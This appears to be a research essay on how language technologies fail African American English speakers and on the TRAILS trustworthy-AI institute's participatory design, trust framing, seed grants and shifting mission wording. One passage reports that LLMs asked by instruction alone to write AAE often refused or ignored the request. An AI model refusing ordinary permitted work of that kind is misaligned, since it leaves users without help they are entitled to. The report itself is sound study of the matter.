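The 2020 survey's third recommendation ends with questions for future research, including what extra burdens fall on communities for whom language systems don't work well. A year later Jay Cunningham, an intern at Microsoft Research from the University of Washington, put much the same question to 19 AAE speakers in a study. Three of the survey's four authors, Blodgett, Daumé and Wallach, also worked on the study, as did Christina Harrington and Michael Madaio.

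The Stanford study that Daumé described to Moehring had already found that speech recognition made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. In *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities*, Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) found that participants dealt with such errors by correcting transcripts by hand, typing what they had wanted to dictate, or changing how they spoke. One participant, a researcher who interviewed Black patients, lost time correcting the transcripts. Another left it to a daughter to use the family's Google Home "because it never understands".

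The researchers call this "invisible labor" because error rates don't record it. If a woman switches to mainstream English before she speaks to her phone, the phone may transcribe her perfectly, and a test can miss the effort she made. People who give up on a product don't appear in its error logs either, and they may never complain, so a team that relies on online complaints may not hear from them. Cunningham and colleagues suggested counting how often users correct the output, type instead of speaking, or switch to mainstream English.

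Some of the harm was to people's standing. One participant asked why the writing assistant Grammarly treated AAE as a typo: "I meant what I said." Another liked automatic correction in emails but turned it off for text messages. The study can't show how common these experiences are, because it had only nineteen participants and recruited them partly through a technology company's internal message boards. The interviews took place in 2021, so they don't describe current speech recognisers.

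Once a model can write African American English (AAE), developers also have to decide when it should. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which English they would want a model to use in seven situations, including email, text messages, customer service and an educational avatar. The options were mainstream English, AAE, automatic matching of the user's own English, a switch the user controls, or no preference. Participants tended to want mainstream English in formal settings and were more open to AAE in casual ones. Overall they favoured being able to choose, and automatic matching was more popular for text messages than in the other situations.

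These answers are hard to interpret because people who use AAE at work may be treated worse for it. Someone who picks mainstream English for email may prefer it or may have learned that it is safer, and a multiple-choice survey doesn't show which. If a company used such a survey to justify making mainstream English compulsory in its office software, it would be building other people's prejudice into the product. A switch that lets users choose avoids most of this problem, because the person who bears the risk makes the decision.

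In a second part of the study, 228 Black Americans judged text by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral alongside real interviews and tweets, without knowing which was which. They rated their agreement with statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). GPT-4o mini's continuations of interviews averaged 1.18 for containing features of AAE, while the real speakers averaged 0.18. Sandoval and colleagues treat the models' AAE as roughly comparable to that of real speakers, but they concede that some speakers might find it excessive. A caricature would also score high for AAE features. On average, the annotators didn't find the models' text mocking, except for Llama 3's tweets, which scored 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for real tweets.

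The models did this well only after the researchers showed them real examples of AAE. With instructions alone, they often refused or ignored the request, so ordinary users might have had worse results. All three models are now old. A model that can imitate AAE may also still serve AAE speakers less well. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports differences in how models reason and explain when the English is AAE. *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) returns to personal experience, this time with AI writing tools, because most discussion of bias in NLP still focuses on system performance.

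Sandoval and colleagues, who were all at Maryland, are the only one of the five groups to acknowledge TRAILS funding. Neither AAE paper lists an author from Morgan State University, the historically Black university that belongs to TRAILS. Cunningham and colleagues finished their interviews well before the institute existed. TRAILS features FairPrism on its profile of Daumé, but the paper lists him at Microsoft Research and doesn't mention the institute.

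### Annotators, informants and co-designers

An annotator answers a question the researcher has already framed. An informant can bring up something the researcher hadn't thought of, and a co-designer helps decide what to build, or whether to build it. People can also be a source of data when researchers study text those people wrote for some other purpose.

| Study | Who took part | Role |
|---|---|---|
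| Pronouns | Crowdworkers; writers of the test documents | Annotators; sources of data |
| Product teams | 35 people interviewed, 267 surveyed | Informants |
| AI-generated text | 206 crowdworkers | Annotators |
| Experiences of AAE speakers | 19 speakers | Informants |
| AAE written by AI | 104 Black Americans surveyed, 228 as raters | Informants; annotators |

The interviews with AAE speakers come closest to the survey's call to start from lived experience. The participants described the harm themselves, and the researchers drew their categories from those descriptions. The survey on AI-written AAE follows that call only in part. It asked Black Americans what they wanted, but from a fixed list, and participants only had to be familiar with AAE, not speak it. Its five authors stated in the paper that one of them was familiar with AAE, and none described themselves as a speaker. They asked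 Black Americans for feedback on a pilot version.

The pronoun study and FairPrism fall further short, because affected people mostly supplied text or ratings. FairPrism did give annotators a box for problems its questions had missed, and some used it to report that the AI had insulted the person it was talking to. Ratings also allow comparisons that interviews don't, since nobody could compare three hate-speech detectors using 19 conversations. A good project might begin with interviews and then use annotators to measure the problems they reveal. The study of product teams similarly combined interviews with a survey, but its participants were the people with power over the systems. Their answers help explain how companies make decisions, which the literature survey also called for researchers to question, but they can't replace hearing from the people who live with the results.

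None of the five studies had co-designers. The interview guide for the AAE speakers included questions about whether they would like to work with technology makers and what an ideal partnership would look like, but the published findings don't include the answers. Several participants blamed the failures on a lack of Black developers. One doubted that hiring them would be enough: "do those people feel comfortable enough to speak up on the issue?"

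## Affected communities and trust in the design of TRAILS

Unlike those five studies, TRAILS focuses mainly on participation in design. According to *Three Universities, National Science Foundation Take on AI's Trustworthiness* (Castillo, 2023), the institute grew out of a University of Maryland proposal that the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, had turned down. The next year, Daumé thought applying again would be too much work. He was still undecided in the third year when David Broniatowski, an engineering professor at George Washington University (GW), suggested a joint bid with Morgan State University.

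The new team had to work out its story, and settled on participation in AI. NSF then sent the team questions ahead of a "reverse site visit", a long interview that Daumé called "one of the more intense four or five hours of my life".

In May 2023 NSF announced seven new AI institutes, including TRAILS, at a total cost of $140 million. TRAILS was to get $20 million over five years, partly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Cornell University became the fourth academic partner. Maryland leads TRAILS, but the institute divides the money so that no university receives a majority of it.

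The subject of trust probably came from the funder. In its call for proposals, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, NSF required every applicant to choose one of its listed themes, and it later announced TRAILS under "Trustworthy AI". It also told all applicants to broaden participation among groups under-represented in science and engineering. Doing so doesn't require consulting the people AI affects. A university can, for example, recruit more Black computer science students without asking job applicants what they think of a hiring tool. These general requirements help explain why the bid was about trust and why it made sense to include a historically Black university, but they don't by themselves explain the decision to give affected communities a part in designing AI.

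### Four research thrusts

TRAILS calls its four lines of research "thrusts". Their names have changed since the grant abstract (the public summary of the award), which appears in the University of Maryland College of Information's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*. TRAILS's *Research* lists the current names.

| Research thrust | Name in the grant | Lead | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
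| Participatory design | Social values | Katie Shilton, Maryland | Involving communities throughout the development of AI |
| Methods and metrics | Technical design | Tom Goldstein, Maryland | Algorithms and tools that make systems more robust and easier to understand |
| Sense-making | Socio-technical perceptions | David Broniatowski, GW | Experiments and psychological measures of how people interpret AI |
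| Participatory governance | Governance | Susan Ariel Aaronson, GW | Rules for data and technology that encourage accountability |

If a city wanted a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefits, researchers in the first thrust might ask tenants what they need from it, and those in the second might make it flag uncertain answers. Researchers in the third would test whether tenants notice the flags and act on them. Those in the fourth would ask what the city has to disclose and who is responsible when the chatbot wrongly tells someone that she doesn't qualify.

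Broniatowski told Technical.ly, in *With NSF support, a group of tech and policy experts teamed up*, that developers had produced measures meant to make AI more transparent, but that hardly anyone had evaluated whether they worked. Virginia Byrne of Morgan State leads community projects on AI and education that connect with all four thrusts, and Valerie Reyna of Cornell contributes research on human judgement. Daumé directs TRAILS and is its principal investigator, but he doesn't lead any of the thrusts.

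### What Daumé means by trust

In the Roadmap interview that TRAILS reprinted, Daumé described trust as the willingness to hand something over to someone else at a real risk to oneself, so trust isn't involved when nothing can go wrong for the person. For example, he trusts Google Maps not to direct him into a river.

His other example was an 18-wheel truck passing him on the highway. He doesn't know the driver, but he trusts the truck to stay in its lane because drivers need licences, the truck carries a phone number for complaints, and there are insurance and construction rules. So trust depends on what he called "social infrastructure" as well as on the machine and the person using it. He thought AI needed this kind of infrastructure, and that the infrastructure was struggling to keep up.

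He also said that "people are very unlikely to trust things that they have no say in". The truck example fits this claim poorly, since few motorists helped write the rules for trucks, yet they trust trucks enough to let them pass every day. If voting counts as having a say, an AI company could satisfy Daumé by obeying the law, without consulting anybody. Accountability seems able to produce trust without direct participation. The better argument for participation is that it can make a system *deserve* more trust, because the people it fails know things that its developers don't. The AAE speakers whom Cunningham and colleagues interviewed, for example, described work that error rates had not captured.

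That argument depends on distinguishing trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system at some risk, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. At the launch, Daumé warned that people "overtrust" AI to do things it can't do and "undertrust" systems that could help them, according to the University of Maryland College of Information's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023). For example, someone overtrusts a chatbot if it wrongly assures her that two medicines are safe together and she takes them without calling a pharmacist.

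Undertrust is harder to identify. Suppose a woman who speaks AAE stops dictating to her phone because it keeps getting her words wrong. She has judged the phone correctly, so this is not undertrust. It would become undertrust if the manufacturer fixed the fault and she kept typing everything. Her neighbour, who speaks mainstream English, may have been right to trust the same phone all along. Trustworthiness therefore has to be measured for particular people and uses, because an average over all users could hide the problem.

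More trust isn't always better. TRAILS launched with the stated aim of having people's trust match the trustworthiness of the system. On its "About" page, however, it describes research that "over time will increase trust in AI", which is good only if the systems earn that trust. In one project from the August 2026 round of grants, TRAILS announced, Broniatowski and Reyna will study reports of AI failures and test whether explanations tailored to people's values rebuild trust better than technical detail does. If such an explanation restores trust in a system that nobody has repaired, it has produced overtrust. The researchers could check for this by comparing how people respond to explanations of repaired and unrepaired systems.

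### Whose trust counts

A résumé filter involves at least an employer who buys it, a recruiter who uses it, and an applicant it screens. The employer may have good reason to trust the filter if it saves time and the new staff turn out well, while an applicant from a women's college may have equally good reason to distrust it.

A job applicant's distrust of a résumé filter has little effect, because she isn't the customer. When TRAILS (2025) announced its third round of grants, Daumé said of people who don't trust AI that "they won't want to use it". This is true of the recruiter, who can go back to reading résumés. The applicant can avoid being scored only by giving up on the job. She also doesn't fit Daumé's definition of trust very well, since she never willingly accepted the risk she bears. An institute that measured success by how many people were willing to use AI could overlook her.

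In 2023 the founders had people like the job applicant in mind. Daumé asked in Technical.ly whether the values in AI systems matched those of "the people who will be impacted", and Laurie Locascio, then the director of NIST, spoke in the NSF announcement of people who "use and are affected by" AI. In its later vision statement, TRAILS called for AI systems that promote human rights and serve "the interests of the people who use them". Human rights might cover the applicant, but strictly speaking the people who use a hiring system are the recruiter and the employer.

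### The grant abstract and the survey

The grant abstract, like the third recommendation of "Language (Technology) is Power", starts from the communities that AI systems affect. According to the University of Maryland College of Information's copy of the abstract, the people most affected by AI's harms are "the communities excluded from participating in AI system developments", and TRAILS will use participatory design with diverse communities to draw out their concerns.

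One reason the abstract gives for worrying about untrustworthy AI is that it "will result in slower adoption". But Blodgett and colleagues didn't assume that a system should exist, and the community affected by software that guesses people's gender might want slower adoption.

The abstract's first goal is to help communities make "informed choices about AI technology adoption". An informed choice can be a refusal, so it would be unfair to read the abstract as a plan to sell AI to reluctant communities. Ethnographers are also meant to study TRAILS itself and its partners, recording how technical choices affect governance, which comes close to the survey's demand that researchers examine their own power. The talk of adoption may come partly from the funder, since NSF asked institutes in its call to speed up "the fielding of AI-powered innovation".

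The survey's second recommendation had less influence. The abstract mentions "the harms that AI systems can cause" without naming one, and Blodgett and colleagues would probably have classed a paper with that motivation as "vague". A short public summary has less room than a paper, but it could have included one example.

### Did the survey shape the institute?

Two pieces of evidence connect them directly. TRAILS's *Hal Daumé III, Director* features the survey as one of six publications, and Daumé told AI or Not that the institute reflected his turn toward human and social questions. Neither shows much about how the team wrote its proposal. A profile page displays what a researcher is known for. Four of the other five papers listed there have no obvious connection to participation and cover topics such as robot navigation and collecting fairer training data. Daumé's remark concerns a shift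 in interests that began years before the survey.

Daumé's comments at the launch may be better evidence. He told Technical.ly that it was great to work with companies such as Google and Microsoft, "but these voices get heard loudly already", and that he wanted a network of smaller companies and public bodies that AI strongly affects. These comments, like the survey, treat unequal influence over technology as part of the problem. Still, many things could have led him to that view, including his years at Microsoft.

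The evidence for other origins is at least as good. Broniatowski proposed the partnership, and the partners chose the theme of participation together. Castillo doesn't record who first suggested it, or whether the rejected Maryland proposal had the same theme. The thrusts also match their leaders' earlier specialties. According to TRAILS, Shilton works on ethics and sociotechnical systems, Broniatowski on decisions under risk, and Aaronson on international data governance. Each could have designed much the same thrust without reading a survey of NLP papers. Participatory design was already an established method when Blodgett and colleagues recommended it, so its presence in both texts doesn't show that one came from the other.

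Daumé has certainly learned from his colleagues as well. He told AI or Not that most of what he knew about AI and copyright came from talking to Robert Brauneis, a law professor at GW and a fellow member of TRAILS. My guess is that the survey may have mattered mainly by making Daumé a credible leader for a project that was only partly technical. A citation in the full proposal, or a recollection from Broniatowski or Shilton, would be much stronger evidence of its influence than similar wording.

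### Participation in the seed grants

TRAILS gives small "seed" grants to start new projects, and these show how far it applies its theme. It announced 17 grants in three rounds between autumn 2024 and August 2026. Based on the short public descriptions, only two projects clearly have people outside the research team helping to design something, though others may involve people in ways the descriptions leave out.

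The first of the two dates from July 2025. According to TRAILS, Sheena Erete and colleagues at Maryland and Morgan State planned a participatory design study with young people, parents and educators. They want to learn how communities define AI literacy and what would make a learning environment that includes AI trustworthy. A parent, for example, might think that AI literacy includes knowing when a school shouldn't use AI. In the second, from August 2026, students will help faculty and public health professionals design a four-course certificate in responsible AI for public health. In both cases, participants shape education about AI, or the conditions for it, more than they shape an AI system.

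Several other grants give the public a narrower role. In one from 2025, members of the public compete to find biases and safety faults in generative AI, while the researchers measure how taking part affects their trust. As testers, they may find harms that the developers overlooked, but the companies decide what to do about them.

Maryland Today's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech* describes a 2024 seed-grant project by a team from Morgan State and Maryland that wanted to reduce educational disparities linked to race and home address. The team planned to take AI tools built to improve teaching in core subjects and adapt them for music, art and physical education. According to TRAILS, the work led to further grants, culminating in $4.5 million from the Gates and Walton foundations to strengthen mathematics teaching. The seed grant was a great success by the usual standards, but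 the project had set out to go beyond reading and mathematics, and its biggest grant brought it back to mathematics. It is unclear whether teachers asked for that or the foundations preferred it.

### Consultation without power

A critic could say that all this is consultation, which can do harm. Residents give up their evenings to explain what worries them about a system, and the developer changes a few screens, then releases it with the community's apparent approval. This criticism applies Blodgett's worry about inclusion to workshops. The abstract's emphasis on adoption strengthens it, because a company that wants faster adoption would pay for the same workshops as market research.

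The best reply is that a university institute can't hand over power it doesn't have, but it can work with bodies that have some. In the August 2026 round, Joseph Dunne of GW and Shilton and Jwan Khisro of Maryland received a grant to study how local governments in Maryland and Washington, D.C. put AI principles into practice, including how officials bring the public into decisions. A county can cancel a contract or refuse to buy a system, and voters can remove officials who ignored them. In Daumé's truck example, the motorist likewise relies on a licensing authority that can take a bad driver off the road.

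The reply holds only if the public is involved early enough. TRAILS describes the project as covering "implementation decisions", but a county may already have bought the system by the time those decisions are made. Participants have power only if someone with authority has agreed to change or drop the system when they object. TRAILS could require such an agreement for its own participatory grants, at least where the partner is a school or a public agency.

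TRAILS will also need to know whether participation has worked. In March 2026, nearly three years after its launch, it funded Shilton and María Isabel Magaña to develop measures of success for participatory AI and apply them to projects from TRAILS and other NSF institutes, according to the University of Maryland Department of Computer Science's *TRAILS Announces 11 Broader Impact Awards*. If the measures are based on the number of workshops and attendance, projects that consult people without giving them power will score well. A record of decisions that changed because of participants would be more informative. The project's title, "Exemplars of Participatory AI Success", suggests a search for good examples, though researchers might learn more from projects in which a developer ignored the participants.

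### From "marginalized" voices to "all Americans"

When TRAILS began in May 2023, Daumé said in the University of Maryland College of Information's announcement that its goals included recruiting and supporting communities "whose voices are often not recognized" when mainstream AI is developed. In November 2024, TRAILS's *Our Mission* still included "centering voices that have been marginalized in mainstream AI". By December 2025, TRAILS still promised on its "About" page to recruit and support communities, but the stated purpose was now "equal opportunities for all Americans" to influence AI and benefit from it.

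The change was incomplete. In February 2026 the TRAILS home page still referred to communities "whose voices have previously been marginalized", and the awards announced that March were meant to give a voice to the communities most affected by new technologies. The new wording covers everyone the old wording did, at least within the United States, but it no longer gives marginalized communities priority. A team that can do only twenty interviews would know from the old wording to start with the people AI serves worst, but "all Americans" gives it no such guidance.

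TRAILS's reasons are unclear, though the politics of the period suggest one. In February 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee, led by the Republican Ted Cruz, published a database of more than 3,400 NSF grants. The committee alleged in *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF* that the grants promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist class warfare propaganda". Its staff had used lists of keywords to examine 32,198 grants with start dates between January 2021 and April 2024. One of their categories covered grants that described people as underrepresented or excluded.

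The TRAILS award, number 2229885, began in June 2023, and its abstract refers to "historically marginalized and minoritized groups", so it could easily have met these criteria. It is unconfirmed whether the committee listed it. The criteria were broad. Undark (2025) reported that the committee listed a project whose leader said it aimed to help throat cancer patients recover faster from radiation therapy. Even if TRAILS was on the list, that wouldn't establish why it rewrote its mission.

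By 12 May 2025, NSF had terminated at least 14 grants at the University of Maryland, according to The Diamondback (2025). One had funded a project by the TRAILS researcher Shilton, separate from the institute, to build a moderation tool that online communities could adapt to their own rules. NSF told her only that the work no longer matched its priorities, and she suspected the reason was the project's connection with misinformation. HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)* still listed the TRAILS award as ongoing in September 2025, by which time the government had committed $17.2 million of the $20 million.
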